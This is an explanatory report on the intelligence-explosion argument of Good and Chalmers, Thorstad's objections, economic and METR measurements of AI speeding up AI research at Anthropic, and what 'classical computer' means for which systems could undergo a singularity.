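# Whether a singularity requires a classical computer, and whether enhanced humans and other beings could undergo one

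## What is a singularity, and what is supposed to undergo it?

A technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, so that intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. The idea developed among statisticians, computer scientists and science fiction writers, who mostly had computers in mind. Academic philosophers took little notice until David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument as premises and a conclusion. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal symposium on that article, credits Chalmers with the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity. Chalmers remarks that an artificial intelligence need not be a classical computer, or a computer of any kind, for the argument to work. If he is right, the argument may also apply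 to machines that exploit unusual physics, living tissue, and people with enhanced brains.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. In a longer extract in Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Good adds the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how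 to control it, and says it is more probable than not that someone will build one within the twentieth century.

Chalmers explains how one better machine could lead to a series of them. A machine more intelligent than any human can design something better than the best machine humans could design. If humans designed this first machine, then it is one of the machines humans could design, so it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

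By Good's definition, the first machine in this sequence is a better designer than any human, but the definition does not guarantee that the second machine will be a better designer than the first. This requires assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument.

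### Three senses of the word

The word "singularity" is older than its present meaning. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who brought the term into use in 1983, thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considers the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of a singularity, and thinks that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

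Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any process in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The core sense, which lies between the two, is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not thinking also speeds up or anything becomes infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had already made a similar division in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, between the schools of accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

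This report follows Chalmers in adopting the core sense, because it keeps the part of the idea that is both distinctive and possibly true. A burst of inventions would qualify in the loose sense even without any increase in intelligence, while the laws of physics would probably rule out every candidate in the strict sense, whatever it was made of. From here on, "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" both refer to the core sense.

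### Getting faster and getting smarter

A speed explosion is a different kind of runaway. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AIs of human ability take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the following one three months, and so on:

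2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. The tenth doubling therefore comes at about 3.996 years, when speed has increased by a factor of 1,024. Infinitely many more doublings would have to fit into the remaining 0.004 years or so of the fourth year.

Chalmers takes this version from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, and credits the underlying argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more elaborate, because it lets the number of researchers grow too. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff assumes

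d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first equation describes money buying new researchers, and the second describes researchers making computing cheaper. He sets *A* at (ln 2)/4, so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive rate of spending. When *R* is 0.1, which at the starting prices means adding a tenth of the human community's capacity each year, that time is about eleven years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the doubtful assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially forever. He still expected at least hundredfold growth within the eleven years.

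Either explosion could occur without the other. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He calls a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and reserves strong superhumanity for a mind of a different quality. Conversely, intelligence could rise from generation to generation while each generation worked at the same speed as the last.

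Gains in speed and intelligence combine well. Chalmers supposes that every two subjective years a machine produces a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Speed would grow much faster, though. The tenth successor would be 1,024 times as fast as the original machine but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy, would stop the process at some point, but he thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit.

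The separation matters for living candidates because neurons, unlike computers, have no long record of getting faster. An explosion among enhanced people might have to happen without the speed-up, which would make it harder to call rapid.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers begins by defining three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions require some measure of intelligence that applies to all the systems in question. Chalmers assumes there is one for simplicity and later drops the assumption. He also stipulates that the measure covers only behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce, so a system can qualify as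 superintelligent whether or not it is conscious.

The argument runs as follows.

1. *Equivalence.* Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. *Extension.* Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification.* Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. *Conclusion.* Absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the waits in the three premises. Chalmers chose these limits to be cautious, since most advocates had predicted much earlier dates. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky once expected a singularity by 2021 (he later marked the essay obsolete), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat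 over one half. The argument does not depend on any of these dates.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war that wrecks the technology. Others are motivational, since people or the machines that come after them might decide that a singularity would be bad and choose not to bring it about. Chalmers does not define a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, because the conclusion would then be nearly empty. If enhanced people stopped improving because they lost interest, that would be a defeater, but if they stopped because a brain can only become so intelligent, they would lack the capacity and the argument would fail for them. Chalmers admits that some cases, such as shortages of resources, are hard to classify, but a lack of capacity,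 rather than a defeater, is what bears on which beings could undergo a singularity.

His extension premise relies on an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. His amplification premise relies on Good's reasoning and the proportionality thesis. He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, and the main one starts from the brain.

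1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A "machine", in the broad sense used here, is a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees little evidence that the brain is an exception, though he does not regard the matter as closed. The second step rests on the steady progress of neuroscience and on the claim that a close enough simulation of the physics would emulate any machine. The third step follows from the definition of emulation if intelligence is measured by behaviour.

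Several contributors to the symposium attacked the first two steps. Awret counts among them the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and Francis Heylighen, who holds that the brain is inseparable from its environment. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that an emulation could include the body and its surroundings too, though this would take more computing. He allowed until the end of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, a second century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its environment. He did not present these figures as science, but they show how much time "within centuries" allows, and why the objection that emulation is merely very difficult has little force against the premise.

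The other argument appeals to evolution.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.

The evolutionary argument is that people can plan and evolution cannot, so people should be able to produce intelligence much faster. But evolution may have succeeded by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in the symposium that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own past, even if it evolves on hardly any planets, so its evolution here is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard it was. They also found some evidence that intelligence is less hard to evolve, such as its separate evolution in octopuses, which this selection effect does not undermine. Chalmers accepted enough of the criticism to give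 the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the emulation argument to support the premise.

### Machines, networks and people

Good wrote of machines, and the labels AI, AI+ and AI++ all contain the word "artificial". Yet computers were never the only candidates. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people
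- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect

He grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification, and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest problems of development have already been solved in humans. Once any of these routes produces greater-than-human intelligence, he saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent entities in even less time. He derived his dates from the trend in computer hardware. Only the first three routes depend largely on hardware, so the dates can't be used to estimate when the biological route might succeed.

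Other writers also left open how such an intellect would be built. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent designers would create the later machines, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said it could be a digital computer, a group of networked computers or cultured brain tissue.

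Chalmers's original article opened by asking what happens when *machines* become more intelligent than humans and create more intelligent machines in turn. In his 2012 reply, he defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent *systems* creates more intelligent systems. He explains in the second footnote that he changed the word so that the definition would cover an explosion among human beings who enhance themselves. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three explosions of AI, driven by AI improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, or in software, chip technology and chip production.

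The broad definition allows for many kinds of candidate, but it does not show that any of them could complete the process. The boldest claim about which beings could qualify is in the 2010 article, where Chalmers writes that "nothing in the singularity idea requires that an AI be a classical computational system", meaning one that applies explicit rules to symbols, as a conventional program does. This is a reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works in that way. In reply to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, Chalmers adds that an AI need not be a computational system at all, which allows for systems whose behaviour no computer could reproduce. Both claims concern what the idea of a singularity requires, and it is a separate question of fact whether anyone could build such systems and whether the systems could then design better ones.

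## What must a system be able to do for its intelligence to explode?

Chalmers argues from human-level AI to superintelligence in two steps. The first, to just beyond the human level, requires only that people can slightly improve a method of producing intelligence. The second, to superintelligence, requires a capacity whose growth makes further growth possible over many generations, which is much harder to establish.

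### Extendible methods

If people produce a system with human-level intelligence by an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve, they will soon be able to produce a more intelligent system, almost by definition. But the method they use may not be extendible. Direct programming probably is, since almost every program ever written has had room for improvement. Researchers who had produced an intelligent system by machine learning could refine the learning algorithm or train for longer. They could do much the same with artificial evolution, which varies a population of programs and selects among them.

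Biological reproduction is today's standard way of creating human-level intelligence, and Chalmers doubts that it is extendible. Parents don't get cleverer children by getting better at reproducing, although genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because past a certain point a more faithful emulation behaves more like the original brain without being more intelligent. Emulations could still speed up the search for an extendible method, because researchers could run them on faster hardware, gather them in large groups or study them to learn how cognition works. Chalmers's argument requires only that some extendible method follows soon after the first human-level system, however that system was produced.

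Anyone who rejects this step must believe that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that people's ability to create intelligence stops at the human level. Chalmers considers both possible but not very plausible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit.

In principle, the sequence could also start with a system well below human level, provided that it could improve itself or design better systems. Chalmers cites AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", a theoretical design for self-improving programs, but notes that they face large practical obstacles. He adds that humans are the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence, and that possibly no system less intelligent than humans can do so.

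### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

Both steps require a scale for comparing people, programs and modified brains. Chalmers measures only behaviour, partly to set aside an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who hold that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. He thinks they are wrong, but prefers not to rest the argument on that, since apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. A behavioural measure also suits the recursion, because a design for a successor is an output, and a machine that produces a better machine continues the sequence even if it understands nothing. The measure applies to both neurons and silicon because it does not depend on what produces the behaviour.

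Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what they are trying to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously.

That is a fair answer, but the choice of scale also affects whether there is an explosion at all. Suppose a system's score rises from 100 to 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, it rises only from 2 to 4. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. Which measures qualify is still open to dispute, because few people have any intuition about what being twice as intelligent as Einstein would mean.

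A more basic doubt is whether intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, lists Chris Nunn and Jesse Prinz among those who question the concept of general intelligence. Many psychologists accept the concept because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Even if these psychologists are right about people, the correlations might not hold in a machine with a very different design.

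### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers avoids the problem by dropping the word "intelligence" and rebuilding the argument from two particular capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. H is some capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. Intelligence served as both in the original argument, but G could be programming ability, for example, and H some specific reasoning ability.

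Let G(*x*) be a positive number that measures how much of capacity G a system *x* has, and define H(*x*) in the same way for capacity H. Let G′(*x*) be the highest value of G in any system that *x* can create. If G is programming ability, G′(*x*) is the programming ability of the best programmer that *x* could build. Chalmers then defines two relations.

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(*a*) > G(*b*), H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*). A system with 10% more G then has at least 10% more H.
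- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level *y*, there is a level *x* such that any system with G above *x* has H above *y*. H can lag far behind G, but enough G will bring any amount of H.

G is self-amplifying relative to humans if two conditions hold. First, humans must be able to create something with more G than they have, so that G′(humans) > G(humans). Second, G must strictly track G′ in every system "downstream" from humans, meaning every later system in a series of creations with increasing G. The second condition is the proportionality thesis, restated for G.

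The induction takes only a few lines. Let AI₀ be present-day humans, and let AI₁ be a system with more G that they can create. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′,

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ G′(AI₀) ≥ δ G(AI₁).

The second inequality holds because AI₁ is one of the systems that AI₀ can create, so its G cannot exceed G′(AI₀). It follows that AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, and after *n* steps

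G(AI*ₙ*) ≥ δ*ⁿ* G(AI₀).

Since δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes every finite level. If G loosely tracks H, H does too. The systems must also use their capacities, and defeaters can prevent this. Chalmers summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity".

Correlation can fail even if self-amplification succeeds. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve social problems or make peace did not improve. Chalmers regards it as an open question how far such capacities go together, and finds an explosion more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He points out that a weaker correlation would be enough, between G and the ability to *create* systems with H. A brilliant but miserable designer might still know how to build happy successors, in which case happiness could increase among the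 successors or in offshoots from the main line.

### Constant and shrinking gains

The length of the sequence depends on δ. If every generation has 10% more G than the last, a hundredfold rise takes

ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3,

or 49 generations. If H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, the number is 73. G does not have to amplify itself forever, as Chalmers notes, only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. How rapid the rise is depends on the design cycle as well: 49 generations of one year would last half a century, while 49 human generations of 25 years would last more than twelve centuries.

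Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... ≈ 1.21.

The first three generations raise intelligence to 18% above the starting level, and all the later ones together add only about three percentage points. Every system in this line is more intelligent than its creator, yet none is ever 25% more intelligent than the humans who started it.

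An explosion requires more than the absence of a ceiling. If the gains shrink more gently, with the *n*th gain equal to 10% divided by *n* (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence still grows without limit, but a hundredfold rise would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Proportionality therefore has to hold, at least roughly, for dozens of generations in a row.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because increases that get exponentially smaller approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his own definitions exclude such a series, since each system in the sequence must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the definitions, but they don't guarantee that the next system will ever exist. That depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers agrees an opponent may question. He was a little disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to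 the symposium focused on that thesis.

McDermott's further objection, that no method is extendible without limits, misreads Chalmers, who uses extendible methods only for the step just beyond human level. After that, Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to think of new methods. Improving a design by small steps, which he calls "hill-climbing", can leave an engineer stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse. In "hill-leaping", a designer sees a promising region some distance away and goes straight there. Chalmers admits that some regions of intelligence may be unreachable by either route.

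If intelligence did level off, speed and numbers might still have much of the same effect. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This would work only for systems that can run much faster or multiply quickly.

### One class of system at a time

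Chalmers allows that the proportionality thesis may well be false of intelligent systems in general, so he restricts it to a class of systems that share some property φ. People must be able to create a system with φ that is more intelligent than they are, and each system with φ must be able to create a better one that also has φ. Because of this last requirement, the class of enhanced people would fail the test if they could build superb computers but could not enhance brains any further, though a class that included their computers might pass.

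φ could be a type of program, a kind of tissue or a species. The inequalities contain no term for a material, so in that sense the requirement is neutral between substrates. But they also provide no reason to think that any particular class satisfies it. Somebody has to supply that reason separately for neural networks, for enhanced humans and for every other candidate.

It is easy to copy the form of Good's argument without its substance. Chalmers did so in a parody based on a suggestion from a teacher in the audience at one of his talks in Berkeley. The parody defines a superteacher as a teacher whom we teach to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

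The definitions of G and G′ help locate the fault. Let G be teaching ability. People can train ordinary teachers, but it is far from clear that they can train one who surpasses every existing teacher, so G′(humans) may not be greater than G(humans). G does not seem to track G′ strictly either. As Chalmers says, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. Training does not change those limits, whereas someone who designs an AI can change the system itself. This is a good reason to treat the two arguments differently, but it also casts doubt on some candidates, because a form of human enhancement that worked mainly through better education would closely resemble the superteacher.

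### Thorstad's case against proportionality

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most direct attack on the proportionality thesis. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that growth would continue at the required rate across many orders of magnitude. He considers such sustained growth an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence from its advocates.

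Chalmers's main evidence is that small differences in the ability to design seem to make large differences to the result. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies first that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still there to make. Sceptics accept that returns were high at some point, and doubt only that they stay high. His second reply is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. The second reply is stronger, because an explosion requires a creator to pass on the same capacity it used, and Turing's example gives no evidence of that.

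Thorstad also has evidence that returns usually fall. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it yielded fewer than one. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years or so from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry used ever more labour and capital while the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that better researchers would also face falling returns, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

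This is strong evidence about research with fixed inputs, but it does not settle the case of an intelligence explosion, in which the output of the research adds to the input. Progress can speed up even as advances get steadily harder to find, if each advance adds enough research capacity. The outcome then depends on whether that capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new advances.

Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human reviewers became the bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, as Claude wrote more of the code.

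Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The choice of scale matters again here, because the Elo rating used for chess and Go is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. This doesn't explain the linear gains in the other three tasks.

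He makes a similar case against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time. Bostrom cites the doubling of computing capacity every 18 months, with roughly constant effort, as evidence that recalcitrance falls. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity contradicts this.

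The strength of Chalmers's argument depends partly on how fast an explosion has to be. Thorstad regards exponential growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion, noting that intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Chalmers's definitions allow decades, so twenty years would be fast enough. He therefore doesn't need the hyperbolic growth that Thorstad finds least credible. But he still needs proportional gains to continue for a long time, and he has little evidence that they would.

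### Returns to research on AI

AI systems already help people build the next generation of AI, so economists can try to measure the returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI progress would accelerate with no increase in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls.

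A higher *A* affects further improvement by two routes. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. A higher *A* also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI contributes more to research. Economists express such effects as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another brings about. Let *a* be the elasticity of the rate of improvement to *A* by the direct route, *b* its elasticity to AI capability, and *c* the elasticity of capability to *A*. Progress accelerates by itself if

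*a* + *bc* > 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* on its own is well below 1, the same pattern that Thorstad's fishing pond illustrates. The feedback through AI has to make up the difference. To see how much this matters, suppose that *A* initially grows at 10% a year and that the total elasticity stays constant.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate over time | Time for *A* to rise a hundredfold |
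|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 180 years |
| 1 | stays the same | 46 years |
| 1.5 | rises | 18 years |

The first row has no ceiling either, but the rise takes centuries instead of decades. The last row would reach infinity after twenty years if nothing intervened. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for such infinite growth, which is close to Chalmers's strict sense of a singularity. An explosion in the core sense could occur at an elasticity of 1 or a little below.

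To apply their condition to current AI, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the elasticity of capability at about 6.5. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

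The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also believe the gain per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points could hide. They call the calculation very rough and do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

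The result depends heavily on figures that the companies do not publish. OpenAI, another developer, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs to research are now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%. Nobody knows how well more AI labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues describe their findings as inconclusive.

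The model also includes a version of Chalmers's distinction between G and H. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. They could accelerate without the broad ones, particularly if AI got better mainly at tasks with answers that are easy to check. Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. If training a model has two necessary parts and AI can reduce the resources needed for only one, further improvements to that part hardly matter once it needs almost none.

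### Measurements at Anthropic

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) counts self-improvement as recursive only if positive "recursive gain" continues along a sequence of systems. A system has positive recursive gain if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. Faster progress alone is not evidence of an intelligence explosion, because progress can speed up even while each comparable improvement takes more work, if more people and machines are working on it. Software developers and coding agents recorded 7.38 billion changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The increase reflects much more work, but not necessarily more progress per unit of work.

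The same caution applies to a figure that Anthropic published that month. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's claim that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. In its post, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The figure doesn't measure how much better the resulting models are, or whether they make the next improvement easier.

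METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs Cunningham, has since tried to measure the effect on progress. It examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and interviewed the company's staff. Its analysis came out on 5 November and is described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about that share. It did not think that growth in computing power explained the change.

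These are the best measurements so far, but they have serious weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders also have to take much of the analysis on trust, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

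METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. McCandlish summarised its view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. Strict tracking would require the models from this faster research to improve the next round by at least as large a factor, and then the round after that. After a single doubling of the pace, with people still directing the work, the intelligence of successive models could either explode or level off after a few generations.

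## Must the system be a classical computer?

Anthropic's Claude models are neural networks that learned to produce code in training, without anyone writing down the rules for doing it. Whether they are "classical computational systems" depends on what the phrase means. Chalmers says that a singularity doesn't require such a system, but he doesn't define the phrase there. "Classical" has three meanings that could be relevant.

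- In the *symbolic* sense, a classical system works by applying rules to symbols, as a conventional program does.
- In the *digital* sense, it is a machine that processes strings of separate digits, such as 0s and 1s, whatever program it runs.
- In the *non-quantum* sense, it is any computer that does not use quantum superposition, in which a unit of information combines several states at once.

The same machine can be classical in one sense and not in another.

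| System | Symbolic sense | Digital sense | Non-quantum sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program on a laptop | Classical | Classical | Classical |
| Neural network on the same laptop | Not classical by design | Classical | Classical |
| Analog computer | Not classical | Not classical | Classical |
| Quantum computer | Depends on the program | Not classical | Not classical |
| Human brain | Disputed | Probably not classical | Probably classical |

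Chalmers's reply to Dreyfus requires the symbolic sense of "classical computer". He takes Dreyfus to hold that the brain is not a "rule-following symbolic system", and he offers connectionist processes, the kind found in neural networks, as an alternative. An ordinary digital computer can run a neural network, so the reply does not require another kind of machine. Dreyfus's objection does not involve quantum physics either. Chalmers would presumably accept his claim in the other two senses too, since he adds that an AI need not be a computational system at all.

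### Intelligence as symbol manipulation

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, stated the symbolic view as a scientific hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They define a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions built from them. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the machine can use it to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The machine can *interpret* an expression that designates a process the machine can carry out. In a payroll program, for example, one expression might designate an employee's salary and another the process of adding a bonus to it.

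According to the physical symbol system hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. Necessity means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

If the necessity claim were true, every being that could undergo a singularity would be classical in the symbolic sense, including enhanced humans. Chalmers's sentence would still be correct, because the requirement would come from the nature of intelligence and not from the idea of a singularity. But the freedom he describes would make no practical difference, because no other kind of intelligent system could be built. Newell and Simon called the necessity claim an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

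How much the hypothesis rules out depends on what counts as a symbol. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau distinguish symbols from signals, according to the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*. If every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory is a symbol, the hypothesis amounts to the claim that intelligence can take digital form, and a neural network on a laptop satisfies it trivially. But Newell and Simon say their hypothesis goes far beyond the familiar argument that a universal computer can carry out any computation someone can specify, because it is also a claim about how an intelligent machine is organised.

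The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a more exact account of that organisation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). A "Classical" system, in their usage, has representations whose parts are themselves representations, and processes that respond to how those parts fit together. Suppose a machine writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The same operation works on "A and B" and on expressions of any length, because the machine responds to their form. A simple network could draw the same inference if one unit, labelled "A and B", excited another, labelled "A". The labels are only there for the reader, so swapping them would not change the network's behaviour, and the unit for "A and B" does not contain the unit for "A".

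Fodor and Pylyshyn add that a classical system need not store explicit rules. Engineers can build the rule for "and" into the machinery without writing it down. A system with no stored rules can therefore be classical, provided that it works on structured symbols.

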